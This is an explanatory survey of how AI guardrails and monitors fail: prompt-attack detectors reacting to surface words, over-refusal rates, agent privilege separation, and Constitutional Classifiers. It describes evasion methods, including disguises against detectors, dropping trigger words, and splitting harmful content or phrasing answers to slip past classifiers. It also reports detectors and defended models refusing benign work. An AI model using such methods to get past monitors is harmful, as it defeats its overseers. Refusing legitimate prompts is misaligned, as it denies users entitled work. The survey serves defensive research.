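In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) agree that detectors that judge individual nodes resist the older disguises. They built Contorter, a program that makes disguises specifically for these detectors, and tested it on Flash, MAGIC, Threatrace and NodLink, another detector of this type.

Their comparison on Flash shows how much depends on the choice of disguise. The figures are averages over eight collections of data.

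| Disguise | Flash's detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Older method, as in the public code for testing Flash's robustness | 85% |
| Older method with more consistent details | 43% |
| Contorter | 8% |

A disguise made for this type of detector hid most of the malicious nodes from Flash. The public version of the older method made the attacks easier to detect, so anyone who relied on that test would have wrongly concluded that imitation backfires against Flash.

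Across all four detectors, Contorter lowered the average detection rate by 59 percentage points, from about 80% to about 21%. In most cases the false positive rate hardly changed, so an operator would have seen no obvious sign of a problem. These figures are for an attacker who knows the detector's design and can check whether a disguise works, perhaps on a copy they trained themselves. When the attacker did not know which detector was in use and could not test against it, the detection rate still fell by around 40 percentage points.

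The effect varied widely between collections. On recordings from the same DARPA exercise as CADETS, the detection rate fell by an average of 86 percentage points. On OpTC, a later DARPA collection with more detail about each event, it fell by about 24 points, mostly because of NodLink, which looks only at processes. Nasr and colleagues think the extra detail helped the detectors and that OpTC also had fewer suitable benign nodes to imitate. But some detection rates on OpTC were already low without a disguise, so they had less room to fall. Flash found only 19% of the malicious nodes in one of the three OpTC attacks, with or without Contorter.

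Contorter's targets did not include CAPTAIN, MirGuard, SHIELD or ProvAgent, and some of these work quite differently. For example, a disguise that changes a neural network's summary of a node has no obvious effect on CAPTAIN's rules. MirGuard is more like the detectors that failed, because it also summarises each node from its surroundings. It did better than Flash, MAGIC and Threatrace, but those tests used the older kind of manipulation.

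## Prompt-attack detectors that react to words, position and topic

Researchers have tested which surface patterns influence detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections by giving them harmless prompts that share words, layout or subject matter with attacks. Many detectors flagged these prompts. Fewer studies have tested whether the same detectors miss attacks that lack those patterns.

### How developers build a detector

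A typical detector is a small language model that developers train further on prompts labelled "attack" or "benign". It turns each prompt into a list of numbers and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model until attacks tend to score high and benign prompts low. Prompts that score above a set threshold do not reach the main language model.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built three detectors this way from about 27,000 prompts, just over half of them attacks. Two were small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The third only counted words and pairs of words and gave each a weight. On prompts held back from training, F1 scores ranged from 0.966 for the word counter to 0.988 for DeBERTa.

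The labels tell the model which prompts are attacks, but not why. If most attacks in the training data contain the word "disregard" and few benign prompts do, a model that reacts to the word will make few errors in training, whether or not it can recognise an attempt to redirect another model. This is called shortcut learning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express the condition for it as

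I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where φ(x) is a surface pattern of the prompt x, z is its label, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels are correct, because the intent then determines the label completely and no pattern can reveal more. But a pattern doesn't have to be more informative than intent to become a shortcut. It only has to be nearly as informative and easier to learn.

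The security-related words that most raised the attack score in Shire and Kim's word-counting detector included "tool", "disregard", "system" and "instructions". A request for help writing instructions that would make a legal research tool resist attackers scored 0.85, well above the detector's threshold of about 0.52.

A detector can even learn to treat the language of a prompt as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guardrail from Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. The guardrail then rated harmless sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", as almost certainly unsafe.

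### Suspicious words in harmless prompts

In 2024 Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu released NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts that contain words common in attacks. It has 113 prompts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A detector that flags many of them is probably reacting to the words.

Li and colleagues tested five existing detectors on the three-word prompts, with and without the suspicious words. They also ran the detectors on about 4,000 ordinary benign prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector wrongly flagged.

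| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three suspicious words | Same prompts, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues report that a single suspicious word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from Lakera Guard, whose false refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher on the NotInject prompts than on the ordinary ones. But the two sets contained different prompts, and each NotInject prompt had three suspicious words. Deleting those words lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must have another cause. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points, which is much better evidence that the words mattered. Deepset flagged almost everything with or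 without the words, so its rate hardly changed.

### The second question in a prompt

Li and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the protected language model instead of adding a separate monitor. Both teach the model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and treat another part as data, so that prompt injections in the data have no effect. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2002 mimicry study, helped develop both defences.

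The test put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt, and the model was supposed to answer both. The table shows how often models gave no identifiable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Defence | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
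| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the defended models treat the later part of a prompt as suspicious. For Llama, a simpler explanation is that the researchers' prompt format put the second question in a separate input field, which these defences teach a model to treat as data. A model that ignored a question there was doing roughly what its developers had trained it to do, although the instructions at the top asked for both answers.

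The Mistral prompts had both questions in the same field, so those results are better evidence of a shortcut. When a prompt had five questions, the Mistral model with StruQ also began to leave questions unanswered from the second one on, while the undefended model kept answering. But the study counted any response without an identifiable answer as a refusal, and the defences also made answers much shorter, so some of these models may have stopped early rather than refused.

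### Unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues tested for topic bias by giving the defended models exam questions in science, mathematics and other subjects far from their security training. Average accuracy over three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign.

According to the paper, this test gave the models one question at a time. Yet five of the six reported averages equal those from the two-question test, which suggests that the researchers reused those results. If so, much of the drop again comes from the position effect. Some of it is probably a real loss of ability, because Mistral's accuracy on the first MMLU question also fell, from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence. But without a comparison to familiar topics, we can't tell from this test whether unfamiliar topics caused the loss.

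Shire and Kim tested the effect of topic more directly, with 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and the instructions that control language models. They took 872 from public collections, chosen by subject, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible. A second person labeled 200 of the prompts without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed on 199.

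| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Public security-related prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word counter | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

These rates don't predict how often a detector would block ordinary users, who rarely write about such things. A help service for programmers or security staff would receive many more such prompts.

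Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts an attack score of at least 0.9, where most real attacks also score. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps. DeBERTa's false positive rate on the public prompts was at least 22.6% on average at every threshold that kept the F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or above, and the other two detectors did slightly worse.

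DeBERTa reacted to phrasing as well as subject. It flagged 59% of the public prompts that were worded like instructions, such as requests to play a role, but only 25% of the others. When Shire and Kim added an official-looking opening to harmless security-related prompts, DeBERTa flagged 92% of them.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

These results suggest that an attacker could get past a detector by avoiding the patterns it reacts to. For suspicious words, the argument has three premises:

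1. The detector flags harmless prompts because they contain certain words.
2. It would not flag a harmful prompt that lacked those words.
3. An attacker can leave the words out without losing the harmful effect.

If all three premises are true, the harmful prompt passes. ProtectAI's results support the first well. The third is plausible, since people can usually say the same thing in other words. But it has to be tested for each attack, because the protected model might respond differently to the new wording.

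The second premise is the weaker one because it doesn't follow from the first. Suppose detector A flags only prompts that contain a suspicious word, while detector B flags those and any harmful request. Both wrongly flag the same harmless prompts, so they get the same score on NotInject. But B catches harmful prompts without suspicious words and A misses them, so a test needs to include such prompts to tell the two detectors apart.

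Neither NotInject nor Li and colleagues' tests contain harmful prompts, so they measure only false alarms. Shire and Kim also measured misses, on a fixed set of attacks. When they wrote new attacks in specialist vocabulary, DistilBERT still caught at least 99% of those that used terms from medicine, law or finance, but only 43.5% of those that used programming terms.

This shows that a detector can miss attacks on an unfamiliar subject, but it is weaker evidence for the second premise than it seems. The word counter caught 91.6% of the same programming attacks, so most of them still contained words typical of attacks. DistilBERT must have missed them for some other reason, which the study did not identify. Both detectors also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal prompts.

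Altering characters did not help the attacker much against DeBERTa and DistilBERT either. They caught almost 99% of the altered attacks, although they had seen the same kinds of alteration in training. Two guardrails that Shire and Kim had not trained caught far fewer, 32% for PromptGuard 2 and 48% for Llama Guard 3-1B.

Those two guardrails also missed most of the unaltered attacks, yet they had some of the lowest false positive rates on the harmless security-related prompts. The detector DeBERTa-PI flagged 80% of those prompts and caught 94% of attacks. A detector that flags more of everything will usually miss fewer attacks, so false positive rates alone are a poor guide to which detector an attacker could get past most easily.

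### Harmful answers to harmless-looking prompts

Output guardrails have a related problem when a harmful answer follows an innocent question. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) measured misses directly, using prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some were translations of existing English tests, and others concerned local customs, taboos and politics.

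LlamaGuard-3 8B, one of the better guardrails in the comparison, judged the prompt and the answer separately. When a safe prompt came with a harmful answer, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong in over 99% of cases, often because the guardrail called both safe. When the prompt and answer were both harmful, it called the answer safe in 41% of cases.

The safe prompts probably did not cause the problem. Tasawong and colleagues also tested the guardrail on the answers alone, and its labels for answers to safe prompts stayed largely the same. Without the harmful prompts, however, it was more likely to label harmful answers to those prompts as safe.

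The 99% figure also depends on how the researchers handled disagreement among labellers. Four people labelled each culturally specific example, and the researchers marked it "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. They then counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive answers as harmful, so a prompt and answer that people disagreed about could become a safe prompt with a harmful answer. The guardrail's threshold may also have been too high, since its F1 score was best at around 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

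Guardrails in the study generally performed well on prompts that mentioned local festivals or public figures, as long as the intent was clear. They did much worse when recognizing the harm required knowledge of a local taboo. An answer that encourages people to break such a taboo may contain no alarming words, so a guardrail without that knowledge has little basis for flagging it.

### Searching for gaps with mathematics

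Testing a classifier on examples can find harmful content it misses but can't rule out further misses. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier would flag everything in a region of harmful content. They trained three harmful-text classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and examined them on toxic language.

Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x₁ to x_d, multiplies each by a weight w, and adds the results and a constant b to get a total z. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always rises with z. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

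z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even that total gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b is zero. In the toxic texts, the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4. At the centre of the box, both numbers are 2, so z is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 and the score is 0.88. At the worst corner, the first number is 1 and the second is 4, so z is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and the score is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the centre and passes the corner.

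All three classifiers failed the test, and they failed again when the researchers used several smaller boxes instead of one. However, the worst corner of a box combines the worst value of each of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it may not correspond to any text that a person could write. The method also cannot turn a point back into words.

Kezins and colleagues also checked the toxic texts themselves and found that each classifier gave some of them scores of 0.07 or less, so the classifiers missed real toxic texts. This makes the result for the single box unsurprising, since a box drawn around 10,000 texts must contain a failing point if the classifier misses even one of them. The proof confirms that the classifiers offer no guarantee, but it gives little indication of how many harmful texts would pass.

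To estimate that share, the researchers replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds fitted to the same points. At the usual threshold, the classifiers flagged 90% of the cloud for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but it then flagged 59 of 100 benign test texts. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test, so the 80% may reflect a weakness that did not show up in that test. It may also reflect a poorly fitted cloud, because the model was too large for the researchers to capture how its numbers vary together.

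### Benign examples that resemble attacks

The most direct way to stop a detector from relying on a shortcut is to train it on data where the shortcut fails. If harmless prompts contain the same suspicious words as attacks, those words no longer predict the label. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts of this kind to their training data and retrained both language-model detectors.

| Detector | Harmless prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
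|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Specially written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Specially written | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The detectors learned to recognise harmless prompts like the ones the researchers wrote, but this hardly helped with prompts written by other people. Using 100 extra examples or all 419 made no consistent difference to the results on public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding real prompts from public collections, which seems the obvious next step.

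HaloGuard's developers applied the same idea on a much larger scale, in a design inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They divided harmful requests into more than 2,400 narrow types and gave each one a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar words but a legitimate purpose. For example, a request about committing arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise it. They used role-play and unusual formatting to disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the disguise would not reveal the label. They also translated both sides of each pair into 46 languages to prevent errors like the one with the Chinese sentence.

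On seven public tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of benign ones. Its average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 was the highest of any open guardrail in the comparison, including some over 30 times its size. The developers attribute most of the remaining misses to wrong labels in the tests.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed. HaloGuard's training data also drew on the published training portions of several collections used in the comparison. The developers excluded the test portions, but the style of the test prompts may still have been familiar. That familiarity could have helped, since Shire and Kim's detectors did well only on familiar kinds of harmless prompts.

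### Labels for intent and arguments for both verdicts

Another approach is to train the guardrail to state the user's intent before it gives a verdict. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to label the intent as normal, risky or attack, then name the type of risk, then decide whether the text was safe.

Intent labels alone raised the average F1 score only slightly, from 0.855 to 0.863 on prompts and from 0.847 to 0.848 on answers. One likely reason is that the labels largely repeated the verdict. "Normal" meant benign and "risky" meant unsafe, while the more informative label "attack" applied to only 1.35% of examples. In addition, another language model assigned the labels by reading the text, so they couldn't add any information about the user that wasn't already in the text.

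The largest single improvement came from a later stage of training. Liu and colleagues ran the model three times on each training example and looked for examples it got right only some of the time. They trained it to prefer its own correct answers, which raised the F1 score on prompts from 0.865 to 0.886. Because they report only F1 scores, it isn't clear whether the model missed fewer harmful prompts or raised fewer false alarms.

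In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) instead have their guardrail model, ARBITER, write the strongest case that a prompt is harmless and, separately, the strongest case that it is harmful. ARBITER then compares the two cases and decides. Many earlier guardrails learned from explanations that another model had written to justify a known verdict, so each explanation covered only one side.

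ARBITER did better than existing guardrails on three public tests, with clear gains on types of data it had not seen in training. Shortcuts tend to fail on such data, so the gains are a good sign. But ARBITER has to write several passages of reasoning for every prompt it checks, which makes it slower and more expensive than a detector that only produces a score.

ARBITER also lists the phrases that led it to call a prompt unsafe, and Islam and colleagues found that its verdicts did depend on them. This makes false alarms easier to investigate. The finding doesn't show that ARBITER has stopped relying on suspicious words, because a detector that reacted only to such words could pass the same check.

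The scores for HaloGuard, DT-Guard and ARBITER come from static tests. In a 2025 study, adaptive human and automated testers got past four well-known detectors.

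## Guardrails that admit only recognised formats

Developers can have a guardrail block everything except a list of formats they expect, instead of training it to recognise attacks. The guardrail can apply the list in different ways, which are easily confused but give very different guarantees. It might pass anything that looks like a listed format, pass only messages that fit a strict grammar from beginning to end, or discard the message and write a new one from the values it found.

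### One date under three rules

Suppose a program receives the date of a meeting from outside and adds it to a user's calendar. The date should look like 2026-04-03.

The loosest rule is resemblance, where the guardrail passes any text that contains digits and hyphens in that pattern. The text "2026-04-03, and bring a cake" passes because the guardrail only checks that something like a date occurs in the text, so the rest could be anything. Cylance's antivirus model had a similar weakness when it classified malware as safe because it contained strings from a game.

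Strict parsing checks the whole text. A parser is a program that splits text into parts according to a grammar. Here the grammar requires a four-digit year, a month from 01 to 12 and a day that exists in that month, with nothing before or after. The guardrail now rejects the cake example and 30 February. But it sends the original text to the calendar, which uses its own parser. If the grammar also allowed slashes, the guardrail could read 03/04/2026 as 3 April while a calendar set to American dates read it as 4 March.

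Rebuilding the date discards the original text. The guardrail keeps the year, month and day as numbers and writes a new date from them in one fixed format. The sender can still choose any of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, but nothing else the sender wrote reaches the calendar. If the parser mistakenly overlooks an odd character, that character is discarded too.

All three rules would pass a false date. If the meeting is on 3 April and the sender writes 2026-04-04, the user will miss it. Comparing fields can catch some errors, such as a meeting that ends before it starts. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a guide published by DARPA, Bratus tells developers to declare every relationship between pieces of data, so that no program acts on an unchecked relationship. A date that is wrong but consistent with the other fields would still pass.

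The security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, also treats parsing and rebuilding as separate measures. It requires content filters on classified systems to validate all data and block any that fails, and it describes converting files to another format as an effective way to make potentially malicious content harmless.

### How detectors treat code and data

Even without an explicit list of formats, a trained detector might learn to treat code or data files as harmless, just as other detectors learned to treat certain words as suspicious. No 2026 study appears to have measured this directly by comparing detection rates for the same harmful content in prose and in a code or data file.

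The most closely related results are mixed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that formatting made some detectors stricter. PIGuard, a prompt injection detector, wrongly flagged 24.6% of passages from software projects' README files, but only 5.6% with the markup removed. In another test, removing the field names from structured data cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%.

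Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling texts as the output of a software tool cut its false positive rate on one collection from 85.6% to 4.4%. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the label lowered the detection rate from 30.3% to 20.1% in one test and raised it from 92.3% to 95.2% in another.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that ProtectAI v2 gave an injected instruction an average attack score of 0.523 by itself and 0.070 inside a document. The document's length could explain the drop just as well as its harmless content, so this is weak evidence that any particular format lowers the score. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two content guardrails on text in unusual encodings and found little sign that either blocked text just because it looked encoded.

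### Traffic that two computers read differently

Strict parsing fails if the monitor and the program behind it interpret the same message differently. Network monitors had this problem long before language models. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe how an attacker can exploit it.

Internet traffic travels in numbered pieces, and the sender resends any that get lost. The copies are normally identical, but an attacker can send two with different content. Some operating systems keep the first copy and others keep the second. In the paper's example, the attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions, which gives 16 possible words. The monitor might read "nice" while the target reads "root", the administrator's account name on many systems. The attacker can also make some pieces expire between the monitor and the target.

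A monitor could follow every possible reading, but the number of readings doubles with each ambiguous position, so 20 positions give over a million. Flagging all ambiguous traffic instead causes false positives, because legitimate networks also produce it.

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites traffic before it reaches the monitor. If two copies of a piece of traffic differ, the normaliser can replace the later content with the earlier, so that the monitor and the target read the same text, even if it is nonsense such as "noct". They found more than 70 such corrections, and their test version could process 100,000 packets a second.

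Rewriting can also disrupt legitimate traffic. One correction stops packets from expiring early, but this breaks traceroute, a common tool for finding network faults. The normaliser also has to keep a record of open connections. An attacker can try to fill its memory, and a careless design would cut off existing connections whenever the device restarted. Normalising only ensures that the monitor and the target interpret traffic the same way, so the monitor still has to recognise the attack.

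### Checking the whole input before using any of it

A group of security researchers later turned this concern into a general approach called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Momot, Bratus and colleagues summarise it in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*. Developers define acceptable input with a grammar, keep the grammar as simple as possible, and have a separate parser check the whole input before any other code uses it. They call the opposite shotgun parsing, where a program scatters its checks among the code that processes the input. By the time one check fails, the program may already have acted on part of a bad message.

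The case for simple grammars is partly mathematical. A computer can always determine whether two simple enough grammars accept exactly the same messages, but no procedure can do this for every pair of more complex grammars. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that systems shouldn't rely on separate parsers agreeing about a complex format.

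Android phones had a flaw of this kind. One component verified the signature on an app's package and another installed the app, but they read the package differently, so an attacker could make a phone install content that the first component had never verified. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. The figure may be too high, because they judged in hindsight and advocated the approach. Still, it suggests that poor input handling caused many of the vulnerabilities, even in a library whose main purpose is encryption.

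Sassaman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to monitors, including the system-call detectors that mimicry attacks had defeated. They argued that a more detailed model of program behaviour is harder to verify and therefore less reliable. Their claim seems right about guarantees but too pessimistic about detection, since detectors that also checked system-call arguments or call stacks caught the Wagner and Soto attack.

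A correct parser doesn't make a program safe, as Sassaman and colleagues acknowledged in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) describes attacks in which every parser works correctly, but a program forwards a user's text to a powerful system without proper limits. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, for example, the visitor may be able to add commands, which the database then carries out as designed. Poll blames the habit of passing data as strings of text, which can express almost anything, and recommends more specific types.

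### Passing on only numbers and choices

Prompt injection is a similar problem, because a language model receives both its instructions and the data it works on as text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies restricted types to AI agents.

These guardrails start from the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It splits an agent into a privileged agent, which chooses actions but never reads untrusted material, and a quarantined agent, which reads that material but cannot act. The quarantined agent stores its results where the privileged agent can't read them. This is enough for summarising an email, because only the user needs to read the summary, but not for fixing a bug, because the privileged agent has to know something about the bug report.

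Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined agent pass on values of four types: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. The privileged agent never receives the original text. Even an injection that took over the quarantined agent completely could only choose among the permitted values.

The quarantined agent can also combine values into lists. Jacob and colleagues keep these lists short because a long list of numbers could encode text. Their calendar test divides a week into 63 one-hour slots, so one slot conveys very little, but a list of five allows nearly a billion combinations. A single whole number with no upper limit could in principle encode text too, so a developer should also limit its range.

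They tried the design on three tasks:

- **Shopping.** The agent looks for a product that matches a request, and the attacker writes a review. The quarantined agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The agent arranges a meeting by email with an outsider, who tries to obtain private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined agent turns the emails into a list of time slots.
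- **Bug fixing.** The attacker adds an instruction to a bug report. The quarantined agent passes on the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the places in the code to look at, with numbers instead of file names. A planner that hasn't read the report then writes three plans. A judge that has read it picks one, but returns only the plan's number.

The table shows how often each agent completed its task without an attack, and how often the attack succeeded.

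| Task | Cases | Completed, undefended | Completed, defended | Attack succeeded, undefended | Attack succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 100 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each task used one fixed attack text, so the results of zero alone are no stronger evidence than those of any other static test. The design is stronger evidence because it gives the attacker's words no direct route to the privileged agent.

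The shopping result is weak evidence about usefulness. Success depended on finding a product with the right features and price, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well. In bug fixing, the defense reduced the agent's successes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the permitted types being unable to convey the explanations in real bug reports.

A fixed format gives weaker protection if it still allows free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single undefended agent. With JSON, a common data format, as the only defence, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. Splitting the agent in two without using JSON reduced this to 0.31% (two attacks), and with both defences no attacks worked.

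### What a valid value can still do

A valid format doesn't make a request harmless. In the bank example from the first section, the thief's transfer of 4,000 euros is a correctly formatted payment. Jacob and colleagues don't try to defend against false information, and they acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined agent to pass on misleading values.

How much harm this can do depends on how the privileged agent uses the values. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If an attacker turns one of the nines into a zero, the average falls from 8.2 to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. The attacker would have to change three of the five scores to bring the median down to zero. Bug fixing has no such safeguard, so a false report could point the agent to working code, which the agent might break while trying to repair it. The test would not have counted that as a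 successful attack, because it only checked whether the agent had created a particular file.

The scheduling agent also has to handle some free text. The quarantined agent writes a description of the meeting, and the software copies it into the calendar without showing it to the privileged agent. But the privileged agent can read the calendar when it arranges the next meeting, so an outsider's text could reach it unless the calendar hides these descriptions from it.

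One answer is to track where each value came from. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent extracts a sender's address from an untrusted email and sends a message to it. The address stays marked as untrusted, so a developer could require the user's approval before the agent sends anything there.

Such marks can also block legitimate work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a quarantined model with access to private notes writes a reply to an email. An injection can't make the agent take an extra action, but it can get the model to quote the notes in the reply the agent was going to send anyway. If the software marks everything based on the notes as private, it blocks the leak but also blocks the reply when there is no attack.

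*CapLite* (2026) restricts values according to what they control. An agent may use a recipient, account or amount in an action only if the user's request stated it. Injected text can still influence dates and times, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer, so the false meeting date would get through.

### Tasks that need free text

Many tasks depend on details that no developer could list in advance. In *Twin Agent*, a later paper from Wagner's group, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue that restricted types often make agents much less useful and that developers have to design the permitted values by hand for each task. Their alternative lets the agent that reads untrusted material send text hints to the agent that acts. The software limits the length of the hints, and a prompt injection detector checks each one.

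Hu and colleagues report that allowing short hints prevented prompt injection in their tests and kept agents more useful than stricter separation did. They expected short hints to be safe because they had observed that successful attacks on the strongest models tended to be long. The protection therefore relies on an assumption about language models, and an adaptive attacker would look for a short attack that works. Restricted types would rule out such an attack because they don't let free text through.

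Restricting what an agent learns from outsiders also doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user. A chatbot has to accept and answer questions in free text, and a request for help with a crime can be as well formed as any other, so its guardrail has to judge what the text means.

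## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that judge free text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built them to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version. Anthropic redesigned it within a year, after its researchers found two ways around it.

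### Written rules as a source of training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category on the list and answers them. The researchers create more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and applying known jailbreaks, and they add many harmless prompts and answers. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

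Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this data: an input classifier that reads the user's prompt and an output classifier that reads Claude's answer. After every token, the output classifier updates a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the software stops the answer there. Waiting to score the complete answer would mean holding back all the text, and users expect to see it as Claude writes it.

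The output classifier does not receive the prompt, so it cannot interpret an answer written in a code defined there. Sharma and colleagues therefore also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

### The 2025 bounty

The researchers worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly every question on a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct details for most of the many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works for one question in ten would be of little use.

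The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten test questions about these weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (the researchers' 90% range was 3,242 to 7,417). Another language model graded the answers using a marking scheme, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

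None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the best attempts exploited the marking scheme more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

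Sharma and colleagues use a model they call illustrative to argue that partial protection is very useful. If a project takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a jailbreak that works for one question often works for similar ones.

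The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable. The researchers then trained a practical version with smaller models and many more examples of harmless content, covering only chemical weapons. On a static test, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

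The people in the bounty programme never attacked this practical version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% describe different systems. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that a bug bounty on the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later programme than the one in the 2025 paper.

### When prompt and answer look harmless separately

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two weaknesses in the first design. One is that an attacker can split harmful content into pieces and scatter them through harmless-looking material for Claude to reassemble, so no single piece looks dangerous to the input classifier. The other is that Claude can phrase its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt, and the output classifier checks only the answer.

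Separate input and output monitors struggle when a question and its answer are harmful only in combination. For example, "Nobody is there until Monday" is a harmless answer to someone asking when an office reopens, but it may be harmful if the question is about a neighbour's house. Many people have good reasons to ask about a neighbour's house, and most of them get some other answer. To stop the harmful combination, separate monitors would have to block every such question or every such answer, while a monitor that reads both can block just the combination.

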